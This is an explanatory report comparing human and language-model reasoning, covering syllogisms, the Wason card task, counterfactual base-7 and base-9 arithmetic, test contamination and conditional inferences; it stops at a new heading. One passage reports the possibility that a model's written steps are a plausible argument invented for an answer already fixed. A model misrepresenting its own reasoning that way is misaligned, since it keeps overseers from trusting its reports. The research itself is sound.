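# Do large language models reason as humans do? Deduction, induction, analogy and reliability on new problems

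## What would it mean for a model to reason as humans do?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, is drawing conclusions from information one already has. Psychologists have studied how people reason, and where they go wrong, for more than a century. Since 2022, researchers have been giving language models problems from these studies. Some think the results show that models reason much as people do, while others think they show that models only imitate reasoning. This section explains which kinds of reasoning are at issue, how a model produces an answer, and what "as humans do" could mean, before the report weighs the results.

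### Kinds of inference

Deduction is inference in which true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a simple example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, she does not own a Honda, so she owns a Saturn. An argument with this guarantee is valid, even if its premises are false. The argument "all toasters are gold, and everything gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid, although its premises and conclusion are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, as in "all whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air."

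An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, so he is a pope. During his papacy every line of that was true, but the argument is invalid because the same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. All basketballs are round and the Earth is round, but the Earth is not a basketball. A reasoning test that marks only final answers can therefore miss invalid reasoning.

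Induction runs from examples to a general rule or a new case, which the examples support but do not guarantee. For example, if every raven on record has been black, we infer that the next one will be black too. Analogy carries a relation from one situation over to another with different parts. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then *ijk* should change to *ijl*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet in both strings, though they share no letters. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines it as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The example does not guarantee *ijl*, since "replace the last letter with *d*" fits it equally well and gives *ijd*. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) counts most arguments from analogy as inductive in a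 broad sense.

### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the longest stage of training, the model goes through enormous amounts of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. The developers then train the model on instructions paired with good replies. For many recent models, they also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. When an attempt ends in a correct answer, the training makes similar attempts more likely.

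Nobody writes a procedure into the model for adding numbers or drawing a conclusion. Any procedure it uses comes from training, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the resulting strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up, and unless it is at or near zero, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 50 additions of three-digit numbers in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, and let it try each one 32 times. It got 8% of them right on the first try and 98% right at least once,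 so whether it can add in base 7 depends on which measure is used. Repeated tries did not help with multiplications of seven-digit numbers in base 7, where the same model failed every problem on all 32 attempts.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

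### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a model reasons as humans do may mean that it gets as many problems right as people do, that it fails on the same problems in the same way, or that its internal process resembles a person's. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A more accurate model can be less humanlike in its errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models about small everyday events, such as what happens to a glass when someone bumps it off a table. Each question offered two completions, one more likely than the other. People chose correctly 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 (87%) and DeepSeek-R1 (90%) did better, but their answers followed the human pattern less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often make. Gemma-4-12b, a much smaller model, matched people's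 answers most closely but got only 61% right.

However, a model can be more accurate than people and still make similar errors. *ARC-AGI-1* is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), two reasoning models beat the average human score of 59.9% on these puzzles, but their wrong answers, like people's, tended towards rules that were too simple. The strength of this tendency varied with the model and the amount of reasoning allowed.

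Both comparisons take people as the standard, but people are not perfect logicians. They show belief bias, accepting a bad argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. They also find the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule with four cards, far easier when the rule concerns something familiar. Such errors are not just lapses of attention, because when Studdiford and Lupyan later repeated questions that people in a second group had got wrong, the same people tended to get them wrong again. They also cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers will often call 798 odd. Human performance and logical correctness are therefore different standards, and a model that accepts an invalid argument because the conclusion sounds right is making a logical error that brings it closer to the average person.

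The claim about inner process is by far the hardest to establish, as addition shows. Suppose a model gets every sum of two two-digit numbers right. There are only 8,100 such sums, so it could have memorised the answers. It could also be adding column by column and carrying, as taught in school, or using some other general method that no person uses. A model that had only memorised these answers would fail on longer sums. But longer sums could not distinguish the school method from the other general method, because both always give the right answer. Even perfect accuracy therefore does not show whether the model adds as a person does.

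Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it reasons as humans do. Anthropic's researchers altered Claude's internal states and watched what changed. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short account of the work, reports that Claude does mental arithmetic along parallel processing paths, which does not sound much like the way people carry the one. Researchers can't safely rely on the steps a model writes out instead, because Anthropic raises the possibility that those steps are a plausible argument made up for an answer already fixed.

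Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a model can really add even if its method is unfamiliar, as long as the method is general enough to work on new cases. A giant lookup table would not qualify. They call the assumption that an unfamiliar method rules out real ability "mechanistic chauvinism". Their argument seems right about ability, but it also means that a model could reason well without reasoning as humans do.

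Shared errors are somewhat better evidence of a shared process than shared scores are, but they are not conclusive, because two different mechanisms can fail on the same problem. The comparison is also limited because researchers can switch off parts of a model and see what changes but, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, cannot directly probe the representations in a person's head. Better experiments on models will not remove this limit.

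### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it in particular circumstances. A test score records performance on one occasion and can misrepresent competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of two students, one who cheats and passes without knowing the material and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. To avoid talk of what a model "knows", they define performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

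Researchers apply the distinction in both directions when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that with language models, researchers tend to apply it in only one direction, doubting good scores but treating bad scores as proof of incapacity. Yet a capable model can also score badly because of the test conditions. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with its reasoning set to the maximum and 14.2% with it set to the minimum. Similarly, a person may be unable to multiply two long numbers mentally but manage it with pencil and paper.

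The form of the question also matters. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or check which one it gives the higher probability. Asking adds a task, because the model must judge the sentences as well as handle their grammar. Hu and Frank, whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that the probabilities often gave the better result.

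Comparisons between people and models are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get only the question. One study found that people did better than models on deeply nested sentences under roughly those conditions. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen then added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

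One could excuse any failure as "only performance", but Millière and Rathkopf accept an outside factor as an explanation only if it actually lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Researchers can easily check the first condition by removing the factor and testing again. The second takes judgement, and people who disagree about what an ability consists of will disagree about what lies outside it.

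### Test questions in the training data

Like the cheating student, a model may score well on a test because it has seen the questions before. Developers train models on text from much of the web, which includes many published tests, often with the answers. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders usually cannot rule it out, because companies seldom publish their training data. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) add in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that larger models trained on more text are more likely to have seen test items and better able to memorise them.

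Writing new questions of a familiar kind only partly helps, because a model may have learned a narrow routine for them. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the conventions behind the questions. They treat a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> from an input *x* to an output *y* under background conditions *w*. When the task is addition, *x* is the pair of numbers and *w* includes the unstated assumption that they are in base 10. Ordinary new questions change *x*, whereas a counterfactual task changes *w* so that the general procedure still works but memorised answers no longer apply.

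For example, one problem in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses their addition prompt, is to add 66 and 50 in base 7. In the right-hand column, 6 + 0 is 6. In the next, 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one seven and four left over, so one writes 4 and carries 1 to get 146. Someone who adds in base 10 from habit will get 116.

Wu and colleagues tested the models of early 2023 on eleven tasks of this sort. GPT-4, the strongest of them, added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. To check whether it had simply missed the instruction about the base, they asked it for the number that follows a given one in base 9, which requires knowing when to carry. It was right 90% of the time. Telling it to work step by step raised its base-9 addition score to 38.6%, and adding sixteen worked examples raised it to 88.4%. Base 8, which is more common in writing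 about computers, was much easier from the start, at 82.3%.

A model that only recited memorized answers would have got almost nothing right in base 9, while one with a fully general method should have done about as well as in base 10. GPT-4 scored somewhere in between, and the researchers themselves say that reasoning and reciting are not a dichotomy. They also acknowledge that the test could understate a model's ability, because base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, or overstate it, because web text surely contains some base-9 arithmetic. They suggest that people would cope with the change given enough time, but only as a hypothesis.

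Some later models have not closed the gap. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model trained with reinforcement learning, with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the problems imposed rules contrary to fact. Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models in bases 7 and 10. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem, with numbers of up to ten digits, at least once in 32 attempts. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems stayed unsolved, more than in base-10 multiplication. Some of these failures may be failures of performance, because the experiment cut off each attempt at 10,240 tokens and the base-7 multiplications used 7,391 on average. All eight were open models released in 2025, well behind the best systems of late 2026.

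## Have models improved on the classic tests of deduction?

Most comparisons of human and machine deduction use two old tests, the syllogism and the Wason selection task. Both are short and have a right answer determined by logic, and people do badly on both. The language models of 2022 and 2023 also did badly, often on the same problems. By 2025 the best models made almost no mistakes on short syllogisms and solved the Wason task far more often than people do. It is much less clear whether their reasoning has become more like people's, and in one respect it has plainly become less like it.

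### The two tests

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) give this example in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since mice also need water and are not flowers. The earlier argument about the pope is invalid in the same way.

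People often misjudge whether an argument is valid because of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues report in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) that participants in a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Participants also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

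The psychologist Peter Wason devised the other test in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other can break the rule. The cards to turn over are therefore the D and the 7, because the D could have such a number on its back and the 7 could have a D. The F doesn't matter because the rule concerns only cards with a D, and the 3 doesn't matter because the rule holds whatever letter is behind it. Most people pick the D, but far more of them also pick the 3 than the 7.

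Few people pick exactly the right two cards. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at under 10%, and *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) puts it at 10–20%. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50%.

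The problem becomes much easier when the rule is a familiar social one. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Most people correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Seals and Shalin put the success rate on such rules at over 70%. The logical form is the same as before, so this is a content effect, like belief bias.

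### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve problems based on well-known psychology experiments. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. In one problem, GPT-3 had to choose which of four cards, showing A, K, 4 and 7, to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. It correctly chose A and 7, although most people choose A and 4.

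Binz and Schulz then listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, and GPT-3 chose A and K. The order of the cards doesn't affect the logic, so GPT-3 had not used a general method to reach its earlier correct answer. They suspected that its training text included the famous version or something close to it. Two versions of one problem are enough to show that the success was fragile, but not how often GPT-3 would have failed.

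GPT-3 also got all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the intuitive one is 10 cents. These are arithmetic puzzles rather than deductions, but psychologists use them to study the related habit of accepting the first answer that seems right.

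In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new puzzles of this sort and compared ten OpenAI models with 455 people. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles daily and takes 60 days to fill a cave, and the question is when the cave was half full. The right answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. As models got better at understanding the questions, they began to give the tempting wrong answers that the questions were designed to prompt. One late version of GPT-3 did so 80% of the time and got only 5% right, while people did so 55% of the time and got 38% right. ChatGPT did much better, getting 59% right with GPT-3.5 and 96% with GPT-4, which never gave the tempting answer. Writing out steps helped, but GPT-4 still got 88% right when told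 to give only a short answer.

Human-like errors appeared as models improved, then disappeared as they improved further. Researchers who tested models only up to GPT-3 could have concluded that larger models become more like people.

Lampinen and colleagues tested five models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for content effects in deduction. They wrote new problems to avoid any that the models might have seen. In the easiest of three tasks, the model had to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The other two tasks were syllogisms and card problems. The preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), reports testing 625 people, plus 360 more who could earn a bonus on the card problem.

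People and models did well on the puddle problems whatever the content. On syllogisms, both did worse and both showed belief bias, mainly by calling arguments valid when the conclusion was believable. The syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models. On the card task, models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. The larger models generally did better than the people, who as a group did not clearly do better than chance. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, but only on realistic rules.

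On the card task, people tended to pick the two cards named in the rule. The models made that mistake less often, but they more often picked a card for which the "if" part was false.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for why a program that learned to predict text would have belief bias. It may have copied bad inferences from the people who wrote its training text. Or relying on belief may be useful for both people and models, because most of what they encounter is believable. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

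*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested syllogisms more systematically. A premise can use "all", "some", "none" or "some are not", and its terms can come in either order, which makes 64 possible pairs of premises. Only 27 of these pairs support a valid conclusion. The researchers filled each pair with unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that prior beliefs would not affect the answers. They compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people from an earlier experiment.

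On those 27 pairs, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The models mostly struggled with syllogisms that people also find hard. For example, given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. That does not follow, because an artist who isn't a baker may still be a chemist. If there are any bakers, the valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, but only 3% of people said so. PaLM 2 also did very badly on this pair at every size.

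The finding that the larger models were more logical than people covers only the 27 pairs of premises that have a valid conclusion. For the other 37 pairs the right answer is "nothing follows", and the models almost never gave it. A model that scored 75% on the 27 pairs and zero on the 37 would score only 32% on all 64. People are also reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but much less so. Eisape and colleagues found that a different way of asking could get the models to give this answer, so part of the failure may lie in performance rather than competence.

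Smaller models from the same year did poorly on the card task. Seals and Shalin gave 350 problems to four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Guanaco, MPT, BLOOM and Falcon). The models solved about 30% of the problems with social rules, when guessing would have solved one in six. Realistic social rules were easier for them than other realistic rules, as they are for people. But when Seals and Shalin reversed the two halves of a rule or described the hidden sides of the cards, scores changed in ways we would not expect from human results. The 70% human score they use for comparison comes from a 1982 experiment, and Lampinen's participants scored far below it, so the gap between models and people depends a good deal on which people are compared.

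Two other studies counted human-like mistakes across a wider range of problems. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) tested models on 61 problems of inference and judgement. The rate of fallacies that people also commit rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, GPT-3.5 showed human-like bias most often, but in only 21.7% of its answers, and most of the wrong answers in the study were not the ones people give.

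### The models of 2025 and 2026

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made the other 120 from those by swapping the premises, replacing the nouns with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", or both. Six models got more than 95% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 99.6%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, got 99.5%. Llama 3.2 1B came last with 51.9%, about what guessing would give.

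Poddar and colleagues' experiment does not support their claim that the best models, though strong on logic, are near chance at judging whether a conclusion is plausible, because they never asked the models about plausibility. They told each model to reply "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it did not. They then marked the same replies a second time, counting "correct" as a judgement that the conclusion was believable. The right answer is the same under both markings in 82 of the 160 problems, so a model with perfect logic would score 51% on "plausibility", close to the 51.7% that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored.

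Their measure of belief bias, which subtracts accuracy on problems where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on problems where they agree, has a similar flaw. Twelve of the 14 models did better on the agreeing problems, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. But the researchers count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which puts most of the invalid arguments in the agreeing group and most of the valid ones in the conflicting group. By their own totals, a model that replied "incorrect" to everything would get 78% of the agreeing problems right and 26% of the conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points without any influence from belief. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap at 46.9 points, recognised only 16% of the valid arguments.

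The results for the best models are easier to interpret, because a model that is right 99% of the time can show little bias of any kind. For the four most accurate models, the gap was under 2 points.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses a better measure. It calculates how much accuracy falls when belief conflicts with logic, separately for valid and invalid arguments, and averages the two falls. This cancels out a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". When Qwen3-14B answered without writing out its steps, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones, a fall of 36 points. For invalid arguments, accuracy fell by only 6 points, from 97% when the conclusion was implausible to 91% when it was plausible. The average fall was 21 points, and it dropped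 to about 1 point when the model wrote out its steps first.

Qwen3-14B's bias also differed from that of people. The strongest effect in people is accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which Evans's participants did about 90% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted only 9% of such arguments. It mainly erred by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They recorded a model's internal state just before it answered, then subtracted the average state before "invalid" from the average state before "valid" to get a direction in the space of those states. They did the same for "true" and "false" judgements about single statements. The two directions were quite similar, with a cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated judgements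 showed little such overlap. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal state while it judged an argument could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Across ten models, those whose validity and truth directions were more similar also showed more belief bias.

This is better evidence than test scores alone, because the researchers changed the cause and saw the effect. It shows that these models partly confuse whether a conclusion follows from its premises with whether it is true, but not that people confuse the two by the same mechanism.

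Near-perfect scores on two-premise arguments do not extend to every test of syllogisms. For *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected questions from human examinations, including law-school and civil-service tests. Seven reasoning models of early 2025 scored between 52% and 73% on the syllogism questions. Liu, Ding and colleagues call the lowest scores near-random for questions with five options, but guessing would give 20%. The scores are not directly comparable with those reported by Poddar and colleagues, because choosing among several answers is harder than replying "correct" or "incorrect".

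For the card task, Abe and colleagues wrote 160 problems. Half used deontic rules, which set out what someone must or must not do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." The other half used descriptive rules that paired things arbitrarily, such as odd numbers and capital letters. A model got credit only for naming exactly the right two cards. These are some of the scores without worked examples:

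| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 98.8% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning model) | 67.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Every model did better on deontic rules, as people do, so the content effect persists even in models that are far more accurate than people. The models tested were all open models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may well do better.

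Abe and colleagues also examined the errors. Wason first thought that people look for cards that would confirm the rule. Later researchers favoured matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. Adding "not" to the rule helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number does not have a capital letter on the other side. A capital letter could now break the rule instead of confirming it, but people still tend to pick the odd number and the capital letter, which is now the correct answer.

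Several models showed the same tendency, but the best reasoning models mostly did not. On descriptive rules, gpt-oss-120b always picked the card that made the "if" part true, and 95% of the time it also picked the card that made the "then" part false, so most of its errors came from adding a card it did not need. The extra card would be relevant if the rule also ran in reverse, which is how people often take "if" in conversation.

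Commercial chatbots also do well on this task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on it in English, Hebrew and Russian. They did significantly better than a human control group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian.

Some papers from 2026 still report belief bias, but it matters which models they tested. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) found in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* that GPT-4, given worked examples, got 100% of deductions right when the content agreed with common sense and 92.4% when it did not. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.7%. These results are weak evidence about current models because the study tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, and limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for written steps.

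Researchers still treat content effects as an unsolved problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on judging syllogisms. The competition divides each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect, so an accurate system loses points if the believability of a syllogism affects its judgments.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests a related kind of reasoning, in which models must revise a conclusion when later information undercuts it. This differs from deduction, where no further premise can make a valid argument invalid. *DERELAB* found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5-mini recognised that new information weakened a conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. A model that has lost belief bias on syllogisms may still hold on to its earlier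 beliefs in other kinds of reasoning.

### Better deduction, or human-like deduction?

GPT-3's failure on the reordered cards is a reason to suspect that it had memorised the answers. Even a model that solves new problems may be using a narrow routine, and Hagendorff and colleagues showed how easily a model can pick one up. When they gave a late version of GPT-3 seven solved puzzles like the one about the bats, its accuracy on such puzzles rose from 12% to 92%. All of these puzzles can be solved by subtracting one from the total time, without considering the doubling. A later model could have learned the same shortcut from its training text.

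Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, including the versions with invented nouns, so memorised sentences cannot explain the best syllogism results. But there are only 64 possible pairs of premises, and a model could have learned which conclusions each pair supports. Poddar and colleagues point out that one can check a syllogism against a finite list of cases. Such a list would work for any nouns, so using it is more than reciting memorised sentences, but it would not help with arguments of other forms.

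Problems with less familiar forms are therefore a useful check. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a program to generate 383 of them, each designed so that a theory of human reasoning predicts a fallacy. In one of their examples, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60% of people say yes, but this doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is the true one. According to the theory, people see that Sally's king matches the first possibility and drop the second too soon.

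Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. Models that users rated more highly were not correct more often on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the fallacies that the theory predicts for people. The correlation was modest (0.36), and the reasoning models could use only 2,400 tokens for thinking. Even so, the result shows that models' general improvement up to early 2025 did not make them better at every kind of deduction problem.

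Belief bias fades in better models, while their remaining errors look more human. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how often a model makes one kind of mistake and the second concerns what its mistakes look like. They also come from different kinds of problems. Richardson and colleagues used imaginary subjects, such as an alchemist's substances, so that prior beliefs would have little effect.

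A model that no longer prefers believable conclusions reasons more logically about syllogisms, but less like the people in Evans's experiment. It may have become more like a trained person, since mathematical education is associated with better results on the abstract card task, though the mathematicians in the study that Lampinen and colleagues cite still got less than half of such problems right. On descriptive rules, gpt-oss-120b got 70% right, and most of its errors came from turning over too many cards.

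## Do models draw everyday inferences as people do?

Most people who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50 euros" conclude that they won't get the money unless they mow the lawn. This conclusion is a pragmatic inference, which is what a listener takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal meaning of the words.

The best models beat people on syllogisms partly because they show little belief bias. In conversation, though, someone who interprets a sentence strictly by its logic can miss what the speaker means.

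### Three readings of "if"

In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. So the promise "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you money" counts as true if you don't mow the lawn, whether or not you get the money. On the stronger "only if" reading, you get the money if you mow the lawn and not otherwise.

Someone who says "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" is telling the listener that there is pizza, whether or not the listener is hungry. The "if" part explains why the pizza might matter. On this reading, the sentence is true whenever there is pizza in the oven and false whenever there isn't.

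| *p* (lawn mowed, or listener hungry) | *q* (money paid, or pizza in oven) | Logic's "if" | "Only if" reading | Pizza reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | false |

The lawn example comes from the linguists Geis and Zwicky. According to *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, they claimed that a listener who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 5 dollars" also infers "If you don't mow the lawn, I won't give you 5 dollars." But a speaker can cancel that inference by adding, in an example from *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals*, that cleaning up the garage will also earn five dollars. Some conditionals hardly invite the inference at all. For example, "If you drink coffee, your heart rate may go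 up" doesn't suggest that nothing else raises it.

Whether people draw the inference also depends on the conversation. Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, showed 98 people videos of a woman called Mary, who pressed three buttons and heard an animal sound from each through headphones. She then said that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. Participants were asked whether the orange button plays a dog too, and could answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Very few said "yes". Among the rest, 65% said "no" when someone had asked Mary which of the buttons would play a dog, but only 22% did when someone had asked her what the blue button does.

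In another experiment, people drew the "only if" inference more often when Mary had tried all the buttons than when she had tried only some. That makes sense if listeners assume that a speaker who knew of another button with the same sound would have mentioned it. Some researchers object that a pragmatic inference should take extra effort, and that experiments have found none.

### The lawn and the pizza

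In late 2025, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues tested 313 people and 25 models on conditional sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish (*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). In one problem, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed it. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got the money. In another, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

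The researchers counted "no" as the right answer to the lawn question and "yes" to the pizza question. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time on problems like the lawn one, but only 57% of the time on problems like the pizza one.

Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table closely. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, treated both kinds of conditional as "only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer on 97% of the lawn problems, more often than people did, but on only 17% of the pizza problems. The other five models fitted neither pattern, and one of them, Falcon 7B, tended to answer "yes" to everything.

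A low score in this experiment means that a model answered differently from most people, not that it was illogical. When the "if" part is false, the truth table allows the other part to be true or false, so "can't tell" is the logically correct answer to both questions, but it counted as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer on 11% of the lawn problems and 3% of the pizza problems. Always answering "no" would have got every lawn problem right, and always answering "yes" would have done the same for the pizza problems. Such low scores on both are what we would expect if the model usually declined to choose.

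On control questions, where the story determined the answer, models did about as well as people. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle the logic of conditionals well but struggle with what speakers mean by them. They attribute this to a "decontextualization bias", a preference for literal meaning that they trace to learning language without using it in the world, but their experiment doesn't test that cause. Neither a model's openness, its architecture nor its training for reasoning predicted its score, and the language of the question made almost no difference.

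When asked in this way, these models answered differently from people who saw the same words. The researchers didn't vary the conversation around each sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that the models are incapable of the human reading. When Evcen and colleagues varied the conversation, most people in one condition gave the answer that lowers a model's score here.

There is also some evidence that models use more than the truth table to judge if-then sentences. The sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is true by the truth table whenever the TV works, but it sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with televisions. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found that models' judgements of such sentences depend both on how probable the second part is given the first and on whether the two are connected. The strength of these effects varied considerably across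 models and prompts.

All 25 models in the lawn and pizza experiment date from 2025 or earlier. More recent work on a related inference suggests one reason why a reasoning model might be so literal. When someone says that some students passed, listeners usually infer that not all of them did, although "some" is strictly true even if they all passed. People also often take "or" to rule out "both". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these inferences in 40 open models and seven closed ones, changing only how much each model reasoned before it answered. More reasoning made 30 of the 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. GPT-5 drew the "not all" inference about 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

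Kou and colleagues also cut off a model's chain of thought at various points and made it answer immediately. The small model Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% after the full chain of thought. At least in this model, the everyday reading appeared early on and later reasoning almost eliminated it.

More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. It moved DeepSeek-V4 towards the everyday reading, and the direction for Claude models depended on the answer format. It also made Qwen3-8B 17.5 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers, such as replying "I wore gloves" to "Did you leave fingerprints?" to mean no. Kou and colleagues didn't test the "only if" reading. Long reasoning can't fully explain the lawn results, because GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also kept to the truth table.

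### Soup, stoves and paintings

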